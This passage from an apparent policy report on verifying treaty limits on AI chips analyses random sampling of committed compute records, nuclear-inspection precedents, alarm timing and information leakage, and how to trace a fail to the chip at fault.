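| Records checked | 1% violate the rule | 0.1% violate the rule | 0.01% violate the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
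| 100 | 63% | 10% | 1% |
| 1,000 | 99.996% | 63% | 10% |
| 3,000 | Almost 100% | 95% | 26% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 99.995% | 63% |

These figures assume that the sampling is truly random and that the audit detects every violation it samples. If the software detected only half of them, 3,000 checks would catch at least one violation 78% of the time, and the verifier would need about 6,000 checks to get back to 95%. Running better software on the old records later could find some of the missed violations, but the new results could also reveal more about the prover's secrets.

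Sampling works well against violations that leave many records. If a whole site did forbidden work for ten days, that work would make up 2.7% of the year's records, and 108 checks would have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them. If only 1% of the chips took part, the verifier would need about 10,900 checks for the same chance. Sampling is a poor way to find a single decisive event, since 3,000 checks have a 0.03% chance of finding one forbidden record among ten million.

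### Random samples with a fixed release date

The prover must not know which records the verifier will check when it commits to them, but it can know when the results will come out. Patton and Podvig (2025), in *Verification Without a Treaty*, work out such a procedure for a state that promises to keep at least 200 of its 300 missile silos empty:

1. The state publishes 200 hashes, each of which commits it to the name of an empty silo. Every entry includes a long random number, so nobody can find the name by hashing all 300 possibilities.
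2. The state announces the date of a demonstration well in advance. Demonstrations take place every six months.
3. The day before, a public random number from the University of Chile selects two of the hashes, and the state reveals both names. Comparing two names can expose a state that listed the same silo twice.
4. The random number also determines which of the two silos the state must show to be empty, with commercial satellites watching.

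Patton and Podvig judge that one day is too short to remove a missile. If the state secretly kept 150 missiles instead of 100, it would have to list 50 full silos as empty. Each demonstration would then have a one in four chance of exposing the violation, and ten demonstrations over five years would have a 94% chance. Holding demonstrations six months apart also limits disclosure. Patton and Podvig count 20 empty silos revealed in ten years, though naming two silos each time could bring the total to 40.

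For chips, the prover could close its log at the end of each month. A public random number drawn the next day would select 3,000 records to check, whether the month was busy or quiet, and the auditing environment would release its result at noon on the 10th. The prover could have more than a day's notice of the sample, because it cannot alter a committed record the way it could empty a silo. But the verifier might not learn of a violation committed on the first of the month until about 40 days later.

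### Schedules in nuclear inspections

Nuclear inspectors already combine regular declarations with random visits. In the "mailbox" system, the operator enters a daily declaration into a tamper-resistant computer and keeps the material on site for an agreed time. Inspectors arrive at short notice and compare the declarations with the material. The operator must therefore make each declaration before knowing whether anyone will check it. By 2006, some fuel plants had used this system for about two decades.

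Boyer, Gordon and Jo (2006), in *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections*, proposed extending the system to detect secret production at uranium enrichment plants. In their example, the operator needs 19 days to make enough undeclared material and avoids the 14 days of the scheduled annual inspection. With r random inspections in the other 351 days, the chance of detection is

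1 − (1 − 19/351)^r

which reaches 50% with 13 inspections. The same 13 visits would catch a ten-day violation only 31% of the time, and a 95% chance would take 104 visits, or two a week. Inspectors can catch the extra cylinders only while they are connected, whereas an auditor with committed chip records can check any past day.

Both sides stood to gain from the proposal. Boyer and colleagues write that inspectors were making up to 21 visits a year but could not detect this kind of production. With 14 random visits a year, operators could ship material sooner, because they would have to hold it for 14 days instead of about 30. For the more urgent danger of highly enriched uranium, operators had already agreed in 1983 to admit inspectors to the centrifuge halls within two hours, in return for a limit on how often inspectors could demand this access.

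The START and New START treaties relied partly on detailed exchanges of data about each side's forces, made on a fixed schedule twice a year. The long interval kept the exchanges from becoming a real-time record of military activity. But the arrangement depended on continued cooperation, and Russia suspended New START in 2023. Both countries promised to respect the treaty's numerical limits, but Patton and Podvig note that the promise became difficult to verify without the exchanges and inspections.

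Remote monitoring can replace some visits, but it can fail. In 2022 the IAEA lost data from its equipment at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia nuclear plant for almost two weeks, according to Modern Power Systems, and the agency's director general stressed that some checks still required inspectors on site. The gap was shorter than the one to three months a state would need to convert spent fuel, but longer than a ten-day chip violation.

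In a report on Iran, the IAEA (2025) warned that the longer it could not verify the country's nuclear stocks, the greater the risk that it could give no assurance about them. A country can move uranium unobserved during such a gap, but a verifier can still check committed chip records after a long delay, provided that the monitoring equipment kept running and the prover kept the data.

### Urgent alarms

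Some violations may be too dangerous to leave until the next scheduled report. An immediate alarm tells the verifier sooner, but its timing again reveals information. A monthly verdict that always arrives on time can carry 1 bit. Allowing an alarm at any hour of a 30-day month adds about 720 possible outcomes and raises the limit to 9.5 bits.

An honest device that raised a false alarm in one month out of 100 would leak at most 0.18 bits a month on average through those alarms. But a malicious device could send all 9.5 bits by choosing the hour of a single false alarm, so false alarms have to count towards the fault budget.

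One compromise is to allow alarms only at noon each day, which amounts to a daily report on urgent violations alone. This limits the delay to a day and the leak to about 5 bits a month. Alternatively, the guarantee processor could stop the accelerators immediately and leave the report until the scheduled date. This would end the violation, but a false alarm would halt legitimate work, and outsiders might notice the drop in power use. The network-tap design cannot do this because it analyses the records later.

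Rival states have little experience with emergency arms control checks. Scher (2026) points out in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* that the Chemical Weapons Convention lets members demand a short-notice inspection of any facility, which the inspected state cannot refuse, but that no member has ever demanded one. American regulators avoid relying on such inspections at home by keeping full-time inspectors at every nuclear power plant, but a rival state would probably find this much harder to accept.

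### Finding the chip at fault

Combining verdicts makes false alarms more serious. Suppose each of 20,000 chips wrongly reports a fail once in a million daily checks, and any fail makes the whole site fail. The site would then fail on 2% of days, or about seven times a year. Each time, the verifier would have to suspect the whole site, whereas separate reports would let it ask for one chip to be replaced.

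Engineers who monitor groups of small networked devices face the same choice. *ESAU* (2026) describes a system that reduces the result for a group to one bit. *On the Design and Security of Collective Remote Attestation Protocols* (2024) describes another, called CoRA, that starts with one bit and identifies individual devices only if the group fails.

A treaty could use the same two steps. In a normal month, the verifier would receive only the site's verdict. After a fail, the prover would reveal the committed record of the chip at fault, along with the neighbouring hashes that prove the record belongs to the original log. Identifying one chip among 20,000 reveals up to 14.3 bits, and the record itself may reveal more. The prover could look for the fault privately before revealing the record, but could not rewrite the log to hide a violation.

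### Comparing the arrangements

The table compares reporting arrangements for 20,000 chips under continuous monitoring. Every scheduled verdict is a pass, a fail or missing, and the leakage figures exclude anything the prover reveals in an investigation.

| Arrangement | Most it can leak in a year | Longest delay | What a fail identifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each chip, daily | 11.6 million bits | 1 day | The chip and the day |
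| Whole site, daily | 579 bits | 1 day | The day |
| Whole site, weekly | 82 bits | 7 days | The week |
| Whole site, monthly | 19 bits | 30 days | The month |
| Whole site, monthly, with alarms at any hour | 114 bits | 1 hour if urgent, otherwise 30 days | The hour if urgent, otherwise the month |
| Whole site, monthly, with a daily hash of all records | 384 bits | 30 days | The month, then the chip and hour once the prover opens the records |

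In the last arrangement, 365 of the 384 bits come from whether each daily hash arrives. If the parties allowed no more than three missing hashes a year, the maximum would fall to 42 bits, about half the maximum for a weekly verdict, and investigators could still trace a fail to one chip. The verifier would have to accept a delay of up to a month. That may be tolerable for a site that needs 116 days to reach the cap, but a site ten times as large would need daily verdicts or a processor that can stop the chips itself.
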